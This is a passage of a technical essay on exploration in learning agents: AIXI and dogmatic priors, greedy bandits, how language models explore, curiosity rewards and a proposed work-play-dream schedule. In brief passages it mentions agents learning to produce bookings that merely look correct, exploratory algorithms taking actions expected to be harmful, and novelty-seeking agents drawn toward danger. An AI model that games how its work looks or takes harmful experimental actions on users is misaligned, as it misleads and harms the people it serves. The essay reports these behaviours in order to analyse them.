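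In principle, a Bayes-optimal agent does this perfectly. It starts with a prior over possible worlds, updates its beliefs after each observation, and chooses the policy with the highest expected total reward. It treats its own beliefs as part of its situation. If s is the state of the world, b the agent's beliefs and k the number of steps left, the value of the agent's position is

V(s, b, k) = max over actions a of { expected reward of a + expected value of V(s′, b′, k − 1) },

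where s′ and b′ are the state and beliefs after the action. This formula contains no separate bonus for exploration. An experiment is valuable because it may change b, and better beliefs lead to better choices in the remaining steps. The calculation for the visitor with ten evenings was a small case, in which one dinner settled all the uncertainty.

The difficulty is the number of beliefs the agent could come to hold. With two success-or-failure options and 50 steps, the agent needs to keep only four counts, but there are 316,251 possible combinations of those counts. With five options, there are about 75 billion. A robot with 10 locations and 4 actions needs 400 counts to record where each action led from each location, and it has about 10⁸⁰ possible histories in 50 steps. Some of these histories lead to the same beliefs, but there are still far too many distinct beliefs for a computer to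 examine. The problem is harder still for a general agent, which doesn't have a short list of locations.

Posterior sampling applies Thompson's idea to models of the whole world. The agent draws one model at random according to its current beliefs, works out the best policy for that model, and follows it for a while before updating its beliefs and drawing again. If the robot draws a model with a large reward at the far end of the corridor, it walks straight there. It should keep the same model for the whole trip, because drawing a new one at every step might make it turn back halfway.

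An optimistic agent instead considers all the world models that fit its evidence reasonably well, picks the one in which it could get the most reward, and plans as if that model were true. As with UCB, the agent either gets the reward or learns that the model was wrong.

Both methods replace planning over beliefs with planning in a single model, which is much easier but still hard in a large world. However, they can miss useful experiments. Suppose a third restaurant serves only dinners worth 0 points, but its owner truthfully tells every customer which other restaurant is best. A Bayes-optimal visitor with a long enough stay would go there once. A visitor using optimism or posterior sampling never would, because it isn't the best place to eat in any plausible model. Similarly, an assistant using either method could fail to ask a user a useful question if asking brings no reward of its own.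 Both methods can also lead an agent into a trap that looks rewarding in the chosen model.

### AIXI and the influence of the prior

A Bayes-optimal agent explores only as much as its prior makes worthwhile. In the restaurant example, if the visitor gives the new place a probability p of being excellent, the break-even stay is 1/p − 1 evenings, which is 3 for p = 1/4 and 99 for p = 1/100. A visitor staying ten evenings who puts p at 1/100 will never try the new place, even if it is excellent, and will never correct that estimate, because dinners at the familiar restaurant give no information about the new one.

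AIXI shows that this problem persists even with unlimited computing power. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 as a Bayes-optimal agent for every world that a computer program could generate. It predicts its observations with a weighted mixture of all these worlds,

ξ = Σ w(ν) · ν,

where ν is a possible world and w(ν) its prior weight. A common choice is w(ν) = 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the world, so simple worlds get more weight. AIXI then chooses the actions with the highest expected discounted reward under ξ.

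The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. The choice of language matters little for an agent that only predicts, because it sees each outcome whatever it predicted, and changing the language changes the number of errors by at most a constant. The choice can matter much more for an agent that acts, because it sees only the consequences of what it does. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a bad choice of language can stop AIXI from exploring at all.

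The main construction is the dogmatic prior. It starts with any computable policy, such as always taking option A, and a world that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy but gives zero reward forever after any departure from it. The prior gives this punishing world a very large weight and divides the rest among all computable worlds as before. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a small threshold δ, the relative weights are 1/(1 + δ) for the punishing world and δ/(1 + δ) for the ordinary mixture.

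With δ = 0.1, the punishing world has 10/11 of the weight. Suppose AIXI expects a reward of 0.2 per step from option A, while B would actually give 1 every time. Even if AIXI were certain that B gives 1 in every ordinary world, it would value switching at only 1/11, or about 0.09, so it stays with A. The punishing world and the ordinary mixture predict the same results for A, so the weights never change. AIXI would consider switching only if its expected reward from A fell to about 0.1.

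In the same way, Leike and Hutter show that a dogmatic prior can make AIXI predict only a third of bits correctly, when random guessing would get half right. If AIXI maximizes only the next reward, the threat has no effect and AIXI predicts well. A long horizon normally encourages exploration, but here it gives the agent more to lose, as it did for the visitor whose trip might end with a bad dinner.

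They also construct an indifference prior for an agent with a finite lifetime. Under this prior, the agent's actions don't affect its expected observations, so every policy looks equally good. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXItl, a variant of AIXI with limited computation, from taking any action.

These priors are artificial, and the constructions don't show that AIXI would behave this badly with an ordinary one. Leike and Hutter say that researchers should regard the languages behind them as unnatural, but it is hard to find a rule that excludes them. One candidate is to require that a short program can translate between the chosen language and a standard one, but the dogmatic language can meet this requirement. For δ = 0.1, running standard programs in it takes only 4 extra bits. Translation the other way needs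 a description of the favoured policy, which can be as short as "do nothing".

The weakness also appears without contrived priors. Laurent Orseau had already proved that AIXI fails to approach the best possible behaviour in some computable worlds. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly, but it may never learn what rewards other policies would have brought. A Bayes-optimal policy does converge to the best one if the agent can observe the state of its world, can always get from any state to any other, and has an effective horizon that grows without limit.

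The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) names Thompson sampling as one way to do this. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, another modified Bayesian agent, approaches the best possible value in every computable world, on average over time and regardless of the programming language. Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent could also meet the same standard by walking into a trap, because the best remaining policy there is easy to find, though it may earn almost nothing.

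## The work phase: serving users on present knowledge

An agent that explores more than is optimal under its own beliefs, as BayesExp does, will sometimes take actions it expects to do harm. Under the Work-Play-Dream proposal, the agent only exploits at work, which keeps such actions away from users. The danger is that an agent that never tests its beliefs may keep serving users badly without finding out.

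### One unlucky try

Suppose a booking assistant can look for cheap fares on two websites. Site A succeeds for 60 per cent of customers and site B for 40 per cent, but the assistant doesn't know this. It tries each site once, then always uses the one with the better success rate so far.

With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the try at A fails and the try at B succeeds. A's observed success rate is then 0 and B's is 1. Later failures lower B's rate towards 0.4, but never to 0, because the first success stays in the record. So the assistant never uses A again. It loses 200 successes per 1,000 customers and cannot detect the mistake from its own results.

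Both first tries may also fail, with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The assistant then settles permanently on whichever site succeeds first. If it breaks ties at random, this will be B 40 per cent of the time. The total chance of settling permanently on the worse site is therefore more than one in four.

A greedy agent corrects its overestimates, because it keeps using an overrated option and sees the results, but it can't correct an underestimate once it stops using the option. A longer trial makes this error less common but doesn't eliminate it. With ten tries of each site, site A still succeeds three times or fewer about 5 per cent of the time, and an assistant that then sees B's success rate settle near 40 per cent has no reason to go back to A.

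Retraining can make this worse. Jiang and colleagues describe a shopping assistant that finds good deals on Amazon, so it goes there more often and collects more data on Amazon's pages. Its developers train it on those data, and it gets better at shopping on Amazon. Eventually it visits no other shop, even if others have much better deals. By then its preference is partly justified, because it is better at using Amazon than at using other shops. The process ends at a fixed point, where the model already fits the data its own behaviour produces as well as possible, so further retraining changes nothing.

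### When differences between users are enough

An agent can sometimes avoid this without exploring at all. In *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017) studied bandit problems in which the agent sees a vector X describing each user before it chooses an option. Option i gives a reward of X·βᵢ plus noise, and the agent has to learn the weights βᵢ. The greedy agent estimates them by linear regression and gives each user the option with the highest predicted reward.

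For example, suppose a number x describes each customer, with values spread evenly between −1 (only price matters) and 1 (only flexibility matters). Relative to an average booking, a booking through site A has value βₐx and one through site B has value βᵦx. The greedy assistant uses A whenever its estimate of βₐ − βᵦ, multiplied by x, is positive. Unless its two estimates are exactly equal, it keeps sending half the customers to each site. If the estimated difference has the wrong sign, the assistant at first sends every customer to the wrong site, but it soon corrects itself because it gets results from both.

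The general condition is called covariate diversity. It requires a constant λ₀ > 0 such that, for every vector u,

smallest eigenvalue of E[XXᵀ · 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0}] ≥ λ₀.

Here u is any difference the agent might estimate between two options, and the indicator 1{…} equals 1 for users who would get the first option given that estimate. The smallest eigenvalue measures how much X varies around zero among those users, in the direction where it varies least. In the example, λ₀ is 1/6.

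The proof has three steps. First, the condition implies that each of two options goes to at least a fraction λ₀/x²ₘₐₓ of users, whatever the current estimates, where xₘₐₓ is the maximum length of X. In the example, this lower bound is one customer in six, while the true share is half. Second, the users who get each option differ enough for the information in the regression to grow in proportion to time. Third, the estimates therefore approach the true weights, and most remaining mistakes involve users for whom the options are almost equally good. If such users are not too common, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of users, the slowest possible rate for this problem.

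The condition fails if all users are alike, as in an ordinary bandit problem, or if each site has a baseline quality that every customer shares. An assistant that badly underestimates B's baseline will rate B worse for everybody, so differences between customers no longer lead it to try B. Without the condition, or with more than two options, Bastani and colleagues could prove only that the greedy agent finds the best policy with some probability. An agent that doesn't find it keeps losing reward at a steady rate.

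They also proposed an algorithm, Greedy-First, for designers who don't know whether the condition holds. It starts greedy and checks whether the data on each option are becoming informative fast enough. If they aren't, it switches to a standard exploring algorithm, or the designer can drop the neglected option. In a Work-Play-Dream schedule, a failed check could instead add the option to the list for the next play session.

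Later work strengthens the case for greedy choice. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) proves that, under similar diversity conditions, the greedy algorithm almost matches the best regret rate any algorithm could achieve. Bastani and colleagues also cite a comparison by Bietti and others, in which the greedy algorithm had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of 524 public datasets. A recommendation service with many varied users and few options may well not need to explore deliberately. The results don't carry over directly to an assistant that can type any command into a computer, because most commands will never look best for any user.

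### What work teaches for free

An agent at work sees the outcome of everything it does. It learns which requests are common, where its predictions fail and what users correct. Steunebrink and colleagues allow a working machine to learn this way. But the agent can't observe how an option it didn't choose would have turned out.

When two options look equally good, the agent can choose between them at random without lowering its expected reward, and the results allow a fair comparison. It should record the probability of each choice so that an analyst can later correct for options it chose more often for some users than for others. If it always uses the same site for the same kind of customer, even a long log will contain no evidence about the alternative.

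A useful log entry would contain the request, the options the agent considered, the result it predicted for the option it chose, and the actual result. Without the prediction, nobody can tell afterwards whether the result was surprising. The agent should also record requests it could not fulfil and promising options it passed over because it had never tried them. It can investigate these in the play phase and build lasting memory from the other entries in the dream phase.

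Results may arrive long after the choice. A booking that looks successful at first may turn out to be wrong at the airport a month later, so the agent needs to link late complaints to the original entry. Otherwise it will learn to produce bookings that look right when they are made, whether or not they are correct.

### Experimenting on users

When an agent explores at work, its users may get worse results so that it can learn. Whether this is unfair depends partly on how much each user will use the agent in the future. A customer who books 50 trips a year may gain from one disappointing search if it leads to better fares on later trips, but a customer who wants a single ticket will not. Bastani and colleagues write that in medicine it may be unethical to give a patient anything but the treatment that currently looks best. They add that one inappropriate advertisement can lose a customer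 permanently.

Clinical trials handle this with rules about consent and uncertainty. An ethics committee reviews the plan, and patients normally learn in advance that chance will decide their treatment, and they can refuse or leave. Doctors should also be genuinely unsure which treatment is better, a condition called equipoise. While it holds, nobody has good reason to think either group is getting the worse treatment. As results come in, the uncertainty shrinks, and many trials have a monitoring committee that can stop the experiment early, which serves the same purpose as Thompson's rule.

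Online companies experiment much more casually. In an A/B test, a website shows two versions of a page to randomly chosen visitors and compares what they do. Visitors rarely know about the test, and often they have consented only to the terms of service. Companies limit the damage by starting with a small share of visitors and withdrawing a version that does badly. Suppose a booking service tries a new method on 1 per cent of its 100,000 customers, and it fails 5 percentage points more often than the old one, causing 50 extra failures. These hardly matter if customers only overlook a button, but they are serious if customers end up without a flight.

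An assistant that spends other people's money is closer to the doctor than to the website. Unlike a web page, it can ask the customer before trying something new, explaining that it has never used a certain site, how much the site might save, and who will pay if the booking goes wrong. Asking takes up the customer's time, so it makes sense only when the possible saving is large enough. If failure would be serious and the customer would gain little, the assistant should keep the experiment for a play session on a copy of the booking system.

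### How language models choose by default

Language models usually make such choices without an explicit exploration rule. The prompt describes the task and lists past results, and the model writes its next action. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave three models from 2023 a bandit problem in this form. In the main version, one of five buttons gave a reward 60 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent. With the most basic prompt, GPT-4 played 20 runs of 500 presses each. In more than 60 per cent of those runs, it permanently stopped pressing the best button.

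The only combination of model and prompt that explored well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summary of each button's average payoff, and an instruction to reason in writing before answering. It failed without the summary. A program can easily keep such a summary for five buttons, but keeping one is much harder for an assistant that receives a slightly different request each time.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, looked for the causes in Gemma 2, a family of fairly small models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They found three, the first of which was greediness. Over 50 steps with ten buttons, when the models wrote out their reasoning, the two larger ones tried 65 per cent of the buttons on average and the smallest tried 40 per cent. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25 per cent.

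The second was frequency bias, the tendency to copy whichever action appears most often in the history, even if it yields little reward. When the researchers filled the history with repetitions of one action, the smallest model chose that action up to 96 per cent of the time. The largest did so only 14 per cent of the time, but it was still greedy.

The third was a failure to act on correct calculations. Schmied and colleagues told the largest model to calculate the UCB score of every button and act on the result. It identified the right button in 87 per cent of its calculations. When it did, it pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it pressed the best button it had already tried. A correct explanation is therefore poor evidence that an agent will act on it.

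Fine-tuning reduced these faults. After 30,000 updates of reinforcement learning on bandit problems, the smallest model increased the share of buttons it tried by 12 percentage points. A one-point bonus for trying each new button raised that share from 50 to 70 per cent. The simplest remedy, making the agent try every button once at the start, worked best. Given that information, the largest model used it well enough to come close to UCB without any fine-tuning.

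### Newer models and misleading names

The same pattern appears in several studies. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose which of two other agents to delegate work to in each of 50 rounds. UCB tried both and then mostly used the better one. The language models settled on one within a few rounds, often the worse one, and stayed with it. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that models learn slowly from results and choose almost deterministically. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, mainly changed how the behaviour looked and left the underlying strategy in place.

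*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) found that the names of the options can affect an agent's choices more than the results do. The three options always gave 75, 50 and 25 points, so one try of each was enough to find the best. The options were labelled with meaningless strings, with accurate names ("Highest", "Intermediate", "Lowest"), or with those same names but "Highest" and "Lowest" swapped. The table gives regret as a fraction of the maximum, so an agent that always chose the worst option would score 1.

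| Policy | Meaningless names | Accurate names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| UCB, which ignores names | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With meaningless names, two of the three models did about as well as UCB. With accurate names, all three did better because they could use the words' meanings. When the names were swapped to be misleading, Qwen and OLMo did very badly. Gemini mostly resisted the misleading names, but it scored 0.56 on a clothing task that required judging the options from general knowledge. Each condition had only ten runs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

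The models also explored much more when the first reward was negative. A designer who reports an overpayment of £20 as −20 may therefore get an agent that explores more than if the same booking were reported as a positive score. Austin and colleagues increased exploration by warning the model about misleading names and telling it to explore. This usually reduced regret when the names were misleading and increased it when they were accurate, so the instruction helps only if the designer has reason to distrust the names.

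### How training reduces variety

Part of the explanation may lie in how developers train these models. In reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming, a model attempts many problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Researchers measure the remaining variety by entropy,

H = −Σ p ln p,

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) and p is the probability of each. If two tokens are equally likely, H is 0.69. If one has a probability of 99 per cent, H is 0.056.

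Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models for 2,400 steps each. On average, 73 per cent of the loss in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in performance came in the first 200 steps. In runs without any measures to preserve entropy, a simple formula fitted the relation between the two:

R = −a·exp(H) + b,

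where R is performance on test problems, and a and b depend on the model and the data. When H reaches 0, performance can rise no further than b − a. For instance, if a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, the model solves 40 per cent of the problems at H = 0.69 and 58 per cent at H = 0.1, and it can never solve more than 60 per cent.

The decline in entropy reinforces itself. If a model gives one approach a probability of 90 per cent and another 10 per cent, training that raises the common approach to 95 per cent lowers entropy from 0.33 to 0.20. Raising the rare approach to 20 per cent would instead increase entropy to 0.50, but the model seldom tries that approach, so training seldom has a chance to reward it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to such training, describes the end result as a confident model that has stopped learning.

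The formula describes training in which nobody intervenes to preserve entropy. With intervention, a model can improve while losing less of it. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) added a term to the training objective that kept a model's entropy near its starting level. The model's score on a mathematics competition kept rising and overtook that of a model trained without the term. Cui and colleagues also improved results by limiting the updates that reduce entropy most. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that a higher temperature delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it.

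Reinforcement learning made Gemma explore more and these models explore less, probably because the rewards differed. In a 50-step bandit problem, the agent can keep pressing a good button it finds at step 5 for the remaining 45 steps, so the total reward includes the benefit of exploring. In mathematics problems, each attempt is rewarded separately, so an unusual attempt that fails earns nothing, even if it provides useful information.

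Training an agent only on tasks can also harm its work. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained small models as agents in text-based simulations of household chores, science experiments and crafting. One version learned only from completed tasks. The other also had one exploration run for every five task runs, and was rewarded there for discovering places, objects and possible actions. With Qwen3-4B, the version that explored completed 77.2 per cent of tasks, compared with 73.9 per cent for the version trained only on tasks.

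The difference was larger in failed attempts. The agent trained only on tasks had a repetition rate of 63.4 per cent, often retrying the same invalid action, and never recovered from an error. The other agent had a repetition rate of 24.9 per cent and recovered from 20.1 per cent of its errors. A rule against exploration at work should therefore still allow an agent to look around when the current job requires it. For example, opening a second cupboard to find the user's cup serves that user, even if the agent also learns something.

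### Defaults for work and for play

Quick commitment and low randomness suit the work phase if the agent has good reasons for its choice. Language models often commit based on a few early results or a promising name, so a designer shouldn't rely on them to rank the options while they serve customers. An ordinary program can track the averages and choose the website, and the model can then make the booking. This also avoids the gap between knowing and doing, since the model no longer has to act on its own calculation.

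Overconfidence is a bad default in either phase. Jin and colleagues found that their standard training made a model more confident in both right and wrong answers and narrowed the gap in confidence between the two. An overconfident agent would be worse at recognising when to ask the customer during work, and it would record fewer doubts to investigate during play.

A model that tries four buttons out of ten and then repeats one of them is tolerable at work, but it would waste most of a play session, using up the supervisor's time without learning much. The designer should at least make the agent try each option once when there are few, hide names that suggest how the options are expected to rank, and use a model whose training rewarded exploration. The tests above mostly involve small or older models, and stronger ones may need less help. When Ye and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.5, released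 in 2025, explore freely, it found 89.5 per cent of what there was to discover. Qwen3-4B found 28.5 per cent, and task-only training reduced that to 18.8 per cent.

The ban on exploration at work is reasonable only if the agent can investigate neglected options at some other time. The original proposal doesn't guarantee this time, so an early mistake could last for years. A designer who adopts the ban should reserve some hours for play regardless of demand. Even then, the assistant can use a copy of the booking system to learn whether a site works, but it has to ask customers whether they would rather have a cheap flight at dawn or a more expensive one at noon.

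## The play phase: choosing what to explore

A play session can start from the neglected options and failed requests that the agent recorded at work. When that list runs out, no user's goal indicates what to try next, and most random experiments would teach the agent little. Designers therefore give the agent an intrinsic reward, which it computes for itself from what it observes. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the total reward as

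r = r_task + β · r_intrinsic,

where β sets the weight of curiosity. In a Work-Play-Dream schedule, β would be zero during work. During play there is usually no task reward, so the intrinsic reward determines how the agent spends the session.

### Surprise

The oldest signal pays the agent for being wrong. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, trace it to a proposal by Schmidhuber in 1991. If the world model predicts that the next observation will be ŝ, and the agent then observes s, the reward is the distance between the two:

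r = ‖s − ŝ‖.

The agent goes where its world model is worst, and the reward shrinks as the model improves.

Rewarding prediction error fails when the model can't improve. Suppose a robot can press an unfamiliar light switch or toss a coin. Let 1 stand for "on" or heads and 0 for "off" or tails. If the model starts by predicting 0.5 for both, each action at first gives a reward of 0.5, the size of the error. After a few presses the model predicts the light correctly and the switch gives no reward, but the coin still gives 0.5 per toss, however long the robot continues. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem because a screen full of static would trap the agent in the same way.

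*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes a test in which researchers put a television in a virtual maze and let the agents change the channel. The television drastically slowed learning, although with enough time some agents still learned to collect the maze's reward consistently. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, found the same trap in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, which has no television. Their software sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random. An agent near a doorway couldn't predict whether one more step would take it into the next room, so it went back and forth between the two rooms. It averaged 400 points, while an agent without any curiosity scored 2,497.

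This can happen even when the world isn't random. A robot that can't see inside an oven can't predict when the bread will burn, so the oven remains a source of reward, like the coin. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) proposes the partial remedy of predicting only changes that the agent could cause or that could affect it. A network learns to infer the agent's action from the observations before and after it, and the world model predicts only the features this network uses. Such an agent can ignore a television across the room, but not one whose remote control it is holding. In the maze, the television slowed this kind of agent too.

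### Novelty

An agent can instead seek out what it has rarely seen. It might count its visits to each state and receive a reward of 1/√n on the nth visit, so the reward for the hundredth visit is a tenth of the reward for the first. Counting doesn't work with camera images, since almost every image differs slightly from all earlier ones.

Random network distillation replaces the count with two neural networks. The target network f has random weights that never change, and turns each observation into a list of numbers. The predictor network f̂ learns to reproduce those numbers from the observations the agent has made. The reward is the predictor's error,

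r = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖².

The numbers are arbitrary, but the method works because a trained network usually makes smaller errors on inputs that resemble its training data. It also avoids the coin problem, because the target gives one fixed output for heads and another for tails, and the predictor can learn both. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) proves that, for idealised networks of infinite width, the expected error equals the variance among many separately trained networks. That variance is a standard measure of uncertainty, but calculating it directly takes far more computation.

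Burda and colleagues' novelty-seeking agent consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, even with no access to the game's score. When the agent received both the score and the novelty reward, it averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human player.

The reward signal fades with use. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) explains that the predictor may eventually generalise so well that even new observations produce little reward. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) adds that the speed of this decline depends on the details of training, so a designer can't predict how much reward a tenth visit to a state will bring.

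Novelty can also attract an agent to danger. Once the agent in Montezuma's Revenge had collected all the points it knew how to get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or stepped between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that these situations stayed novel because they are hard to reach and survive. The agent also explored more rooms when the researchers let its novelty reward continue past "game over". This makes sense in a game, where an agent that dies can start again, but a robot trained in the same way would have little reason to avoid breaking its arm.

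The method also doesn't produce long-term plans. To finish the level, the player has to save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on easier ones. The novelty reward provided too little incentive to save them, and the agent rarely did.

### Progress

An agent can avoid both the coin and the wall clock if it is paid for getting better at predicting. The reward for learning progress is

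r = e_old − e_new,

where e_old is the world model's error before some training and e_new is its error afterwards. Suppose a household robot has four possible activities, with these average errors:

| Activity | Error now | Error after an hour's practice | Lowest error it could ever reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a clock | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Watching static | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Pouring from a new jug | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
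| Catching a ball | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

A robot that seeks surprise will watch static, because static stays unpredictable, while a robot that seeks learning progress will practise with the jug, because that is the only activity it can get better at in an hour.

The robot can earn rewards without getting better at prediction if it measures progress on the same data it has just learned from. Suppose it watches a fair coin being tossed and moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards each result. If it predicts 0.5 and the coin lands heads, its prediction moves to 0.55, so its error on that toss falls from 0.5 to 0.45. The robot earns 0.05, although it is no better at predicting the next toss, and it can go on earning about 0.05 a toss forever.

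Hou and colleagues avoid this by testing the world model on a new observation before training on it. A second network estimates the mean squared error the previous version of the model would have made, and the reward is the logarithm of that estimate minus the logarithm of the current error. If the estimate is 0.04 and the current error is 0.01, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39. For the coin, the two errors are equal on average. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, the researchers prove that the reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing. Their agent explored more of a noisy 3D maze than agents using earlier methods, and scored higher on Atari games.

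Another weakness is that the reward ignores forgetting. If an hour with the jug reduces the robot's error on the jug by 1.0 but raises its error on drawers by 1.5, the robot still earns 1.0, although its world model has become worse overall. It can then earn another 1.5 by relearning the drawers.

Bhaskara and Wang therefore start from the total change in error over everything the agent has experienced. Computing this directly would mean running the model on the whole history after every step. But if later rewards count as much as earlier ones, most of the terms cancel. For each experience, only the error when the agent had it and the error at the end of training remain, which gives

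r = e_now − e_final.

The value of e_final isn't known in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it from the errors that remain after each update. In a small grid world that mixed learnable and random events, this reward produced a more accurate world model than rewards based on surprise, visit counts or random network distillation.

If the robot knew the last column of the table exactly, it would practise catching, where it can still reduce its error by 3.0. But a critic that has seen only errors of about 4.0 would estimate that the error cannot fall below 4.0. Methods of this kind treat any skill that takes long practice before the first improvement the same way they treat static, so a supervisor may have to keep the robot practising.

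### Compression

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, applies the idea of progress to the agent's entire history. This is the theory of curiosity on which the Work-Play-Dream proposal draws. The agent stores everything it observes and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it. If L is the length of the encoded history in bits, the reward for finding a better encoding is

r = L_old − L_new.

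Suppose a robot has stored 1,000 door openings at 20 bits each, or 20,000 bits in total. It then discovers that turning the handle opens the door. If the rule takes 500 bits to write down and shortens each record to 2 bits, the total falls to 2,500 bits, and the robot's reward is the 17,500 bits saved. Opening the door again earns almost nothing. Sitting in the dark earns nothing because the record is already short, and watching static earns nothing because no rule can shorten it. A change to the encoding that made older records longer would reduce the reward.

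No general method can find the shortest encoding of data, so the reward depends on which patterns the agent's compressor can find. A screen showing the digits of pi follows a short rule, but most compressors would treat it like static. Re-encoding a long history also takes a lot of computation. Schmidhuber assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help the agent, and explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity is harmful. In a play session, the supervisor has to deal with that possibility.

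None of these rewards accounts for the resources an experiment uses. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026), a research agenda, proposes reducing the reward for learning progress by a penalty for the resources used in observation, action, computation and storage. If an hour with the jug brings progress of 1.0 with a penalty of 0.3, and an hour with a drawer brings 0.8 with a penalty of 0.05, the robot should choose the drawer, because its net reward is 0.75 rather than 0.7. To set the penalty, the designer has to decide how much progress a unit of electricity is worth.

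### Inventing problems

A curious agent may learn to predict what a jug will do without ever setting out to fill a glass. Schmidhuber (2013), in *PowerPlay*, proposed an agent that invents problems and learns to solve them. It searches through pairs, each consisting of a new task and a modification of its problem-solving program, and accepts the first pair that passes three tests:

1. The present program cannot solve the new task.
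2. The modified program can solve it.
3. The modified program can still solve every task the agent learned earlier.

The agent then starts again from the modified program. Because the search begins with pairs that are short to describe and quick to check, it tends to find the simplest problem the agent can't yet solve. A robot that can carry an empty tray might next learn to carry one with a cup on it, long before it tries a tray of full glasses. Doing an old task with less time or memory also counts as a new task, so the search can include practicing a known skill, such as tying shoelaces. A designer can require a minimum saving to prevent an endless series of tiny improvements.

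The third test prevents forgetting but can take up most of the agent's time. After 1,000 tasks of one minute each, a full retest takes nearly 17 hours. If the program consists of separate modules, the agent has to retest only the tasks that use the changed module, which might take 20 minutes. Passing the test is also stronger evidence in a simulation that always behaves the same way than in a kitchen, where a tray may stay level by luck.

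The simplest unsolved problem may be pointless. After learning to carry a cup in the middle of the tray, the robot might learn to carry it on the left, then on the right. Schmidhuber hopes that self-taught skills will help with problems that users pose later, as children's games seem to, but none of the three tests favours useful tasks.

Other agents set themselves goals without such strict tests. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) describes several, including Voyager, which uses a language model to propose a series of goals in the game Minecraft and stores programs that pass a check. Unlike random moves, a goal keeps an agent's actions consistent over a long trip. A language model can also draw on what people have written about which skills are useful, though it may favour goals with promising names, as it did with buttons in the bandit tests.

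### Preparing for any task

Play is useful to an agent's users only if it helps with tasks they haven't named yet. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) calculated how much exploration an agent needs to be ready for every possible task in a world with S states and A actions. The world resets after each episode of H steps.

In the exploration phase, the agent records what happens but receives no reward. In the planning phase, it can no longer act. It is told the reward, between 0 and 1, for each action in each state, and must use its records to find a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. The same records must be good enough for any choice of these rewards.

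The agent explores by setting itself one small task after another. For each state and each step of an episode, it pretends that being in that state at that step is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm teaches it to get there, and on arrival it picks an action at random. It then runs the policies it has learned in random order and records the results. In the planning phase, it estimates how likely each action is to lead from one state to another by

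P(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a),

where N(s, a) is the number of times it took action a in state s, and N(s, a, s′) is the number of times this led to state s′. It then plans as if these estimates were exact.

Some states are almost impossible to reach, and the agent can safely ignore them. Suppose it ignores a state at a given step if every policy reaches it at that step with probability below δ = ε/(2SH²). There are at most S·H combinations of state and step, so under any policy the chance of meeting an ignored one is at most S·H·δ. The total reward in an episode is at most H, so ignoring these combinations reduces the expected total reward by at most S·H²·δ = ε/2.

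If the agent knows the reward in advance, the number of episodes it needs grows in proportion to SAH²/ε². If it must be ready for any reward, the number grows at least in proportion to S²AH²/ε², whatever method it uses. The algorithm above matches this bound in S, A and ε, apart from logarithms and smaller terms, but needs up to H³ times as many episodes as the bound requires. Ignoring constant factors, a robot with 100 states would therefore need at least 100 times as much experience to prepare for every task as to prepare for one.

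An agent with a known reward needs to learn only how good the result of each action is on average. If the reward may be anything, any difference in where an action leads could matter later, so the agent has to learn the probability of every possible result.

Suppose exploring for a single known task takes one day. Preparing for every task would then take at least 100 days, so it could save time only if users ask for more than 100 different tasks. Preparing for every task might still be necessary if the agent is not allowed to explore once a task arrives, as in the Work-Play-Dream proposal.

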